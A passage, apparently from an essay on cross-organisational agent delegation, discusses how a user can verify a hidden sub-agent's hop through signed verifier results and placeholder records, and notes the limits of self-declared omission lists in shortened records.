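Some conditions can still hold if the user receives an independent verifier's signed result about C instead of the evidence. The result must include C's signing key and the nonce, or she can't connect it to her job.

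Hiding an agent's identity is harder. If B leaves C out of the records, the user can't distinguish a hop that C's company wants to keep private from one that B is concealing. The records would have to include a placeholder for C, with a random name, a verifier's signed result, and the usual signatures, made with a key that C uses only for this job. The user could then count three hops and check that the third passed, without learning who C is.

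She also couldn't apply her own rules about companies, because she couldn't tell from the placeholder whether her firm has banned C's company. The verifier could check the ban for her, but only if she disclosed the list of banned companies to it.

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* proposes that each shortened record state which fields it omits, the authority for omitting them, and its intended audience. The user can then refuse the record as insufficient, or accept it for a harmless question and ask for more before she sends anything sensitive. But the company that omitted the fields also writes the list of omissions, and a signature on that list doesn't prove that the original record was complete.
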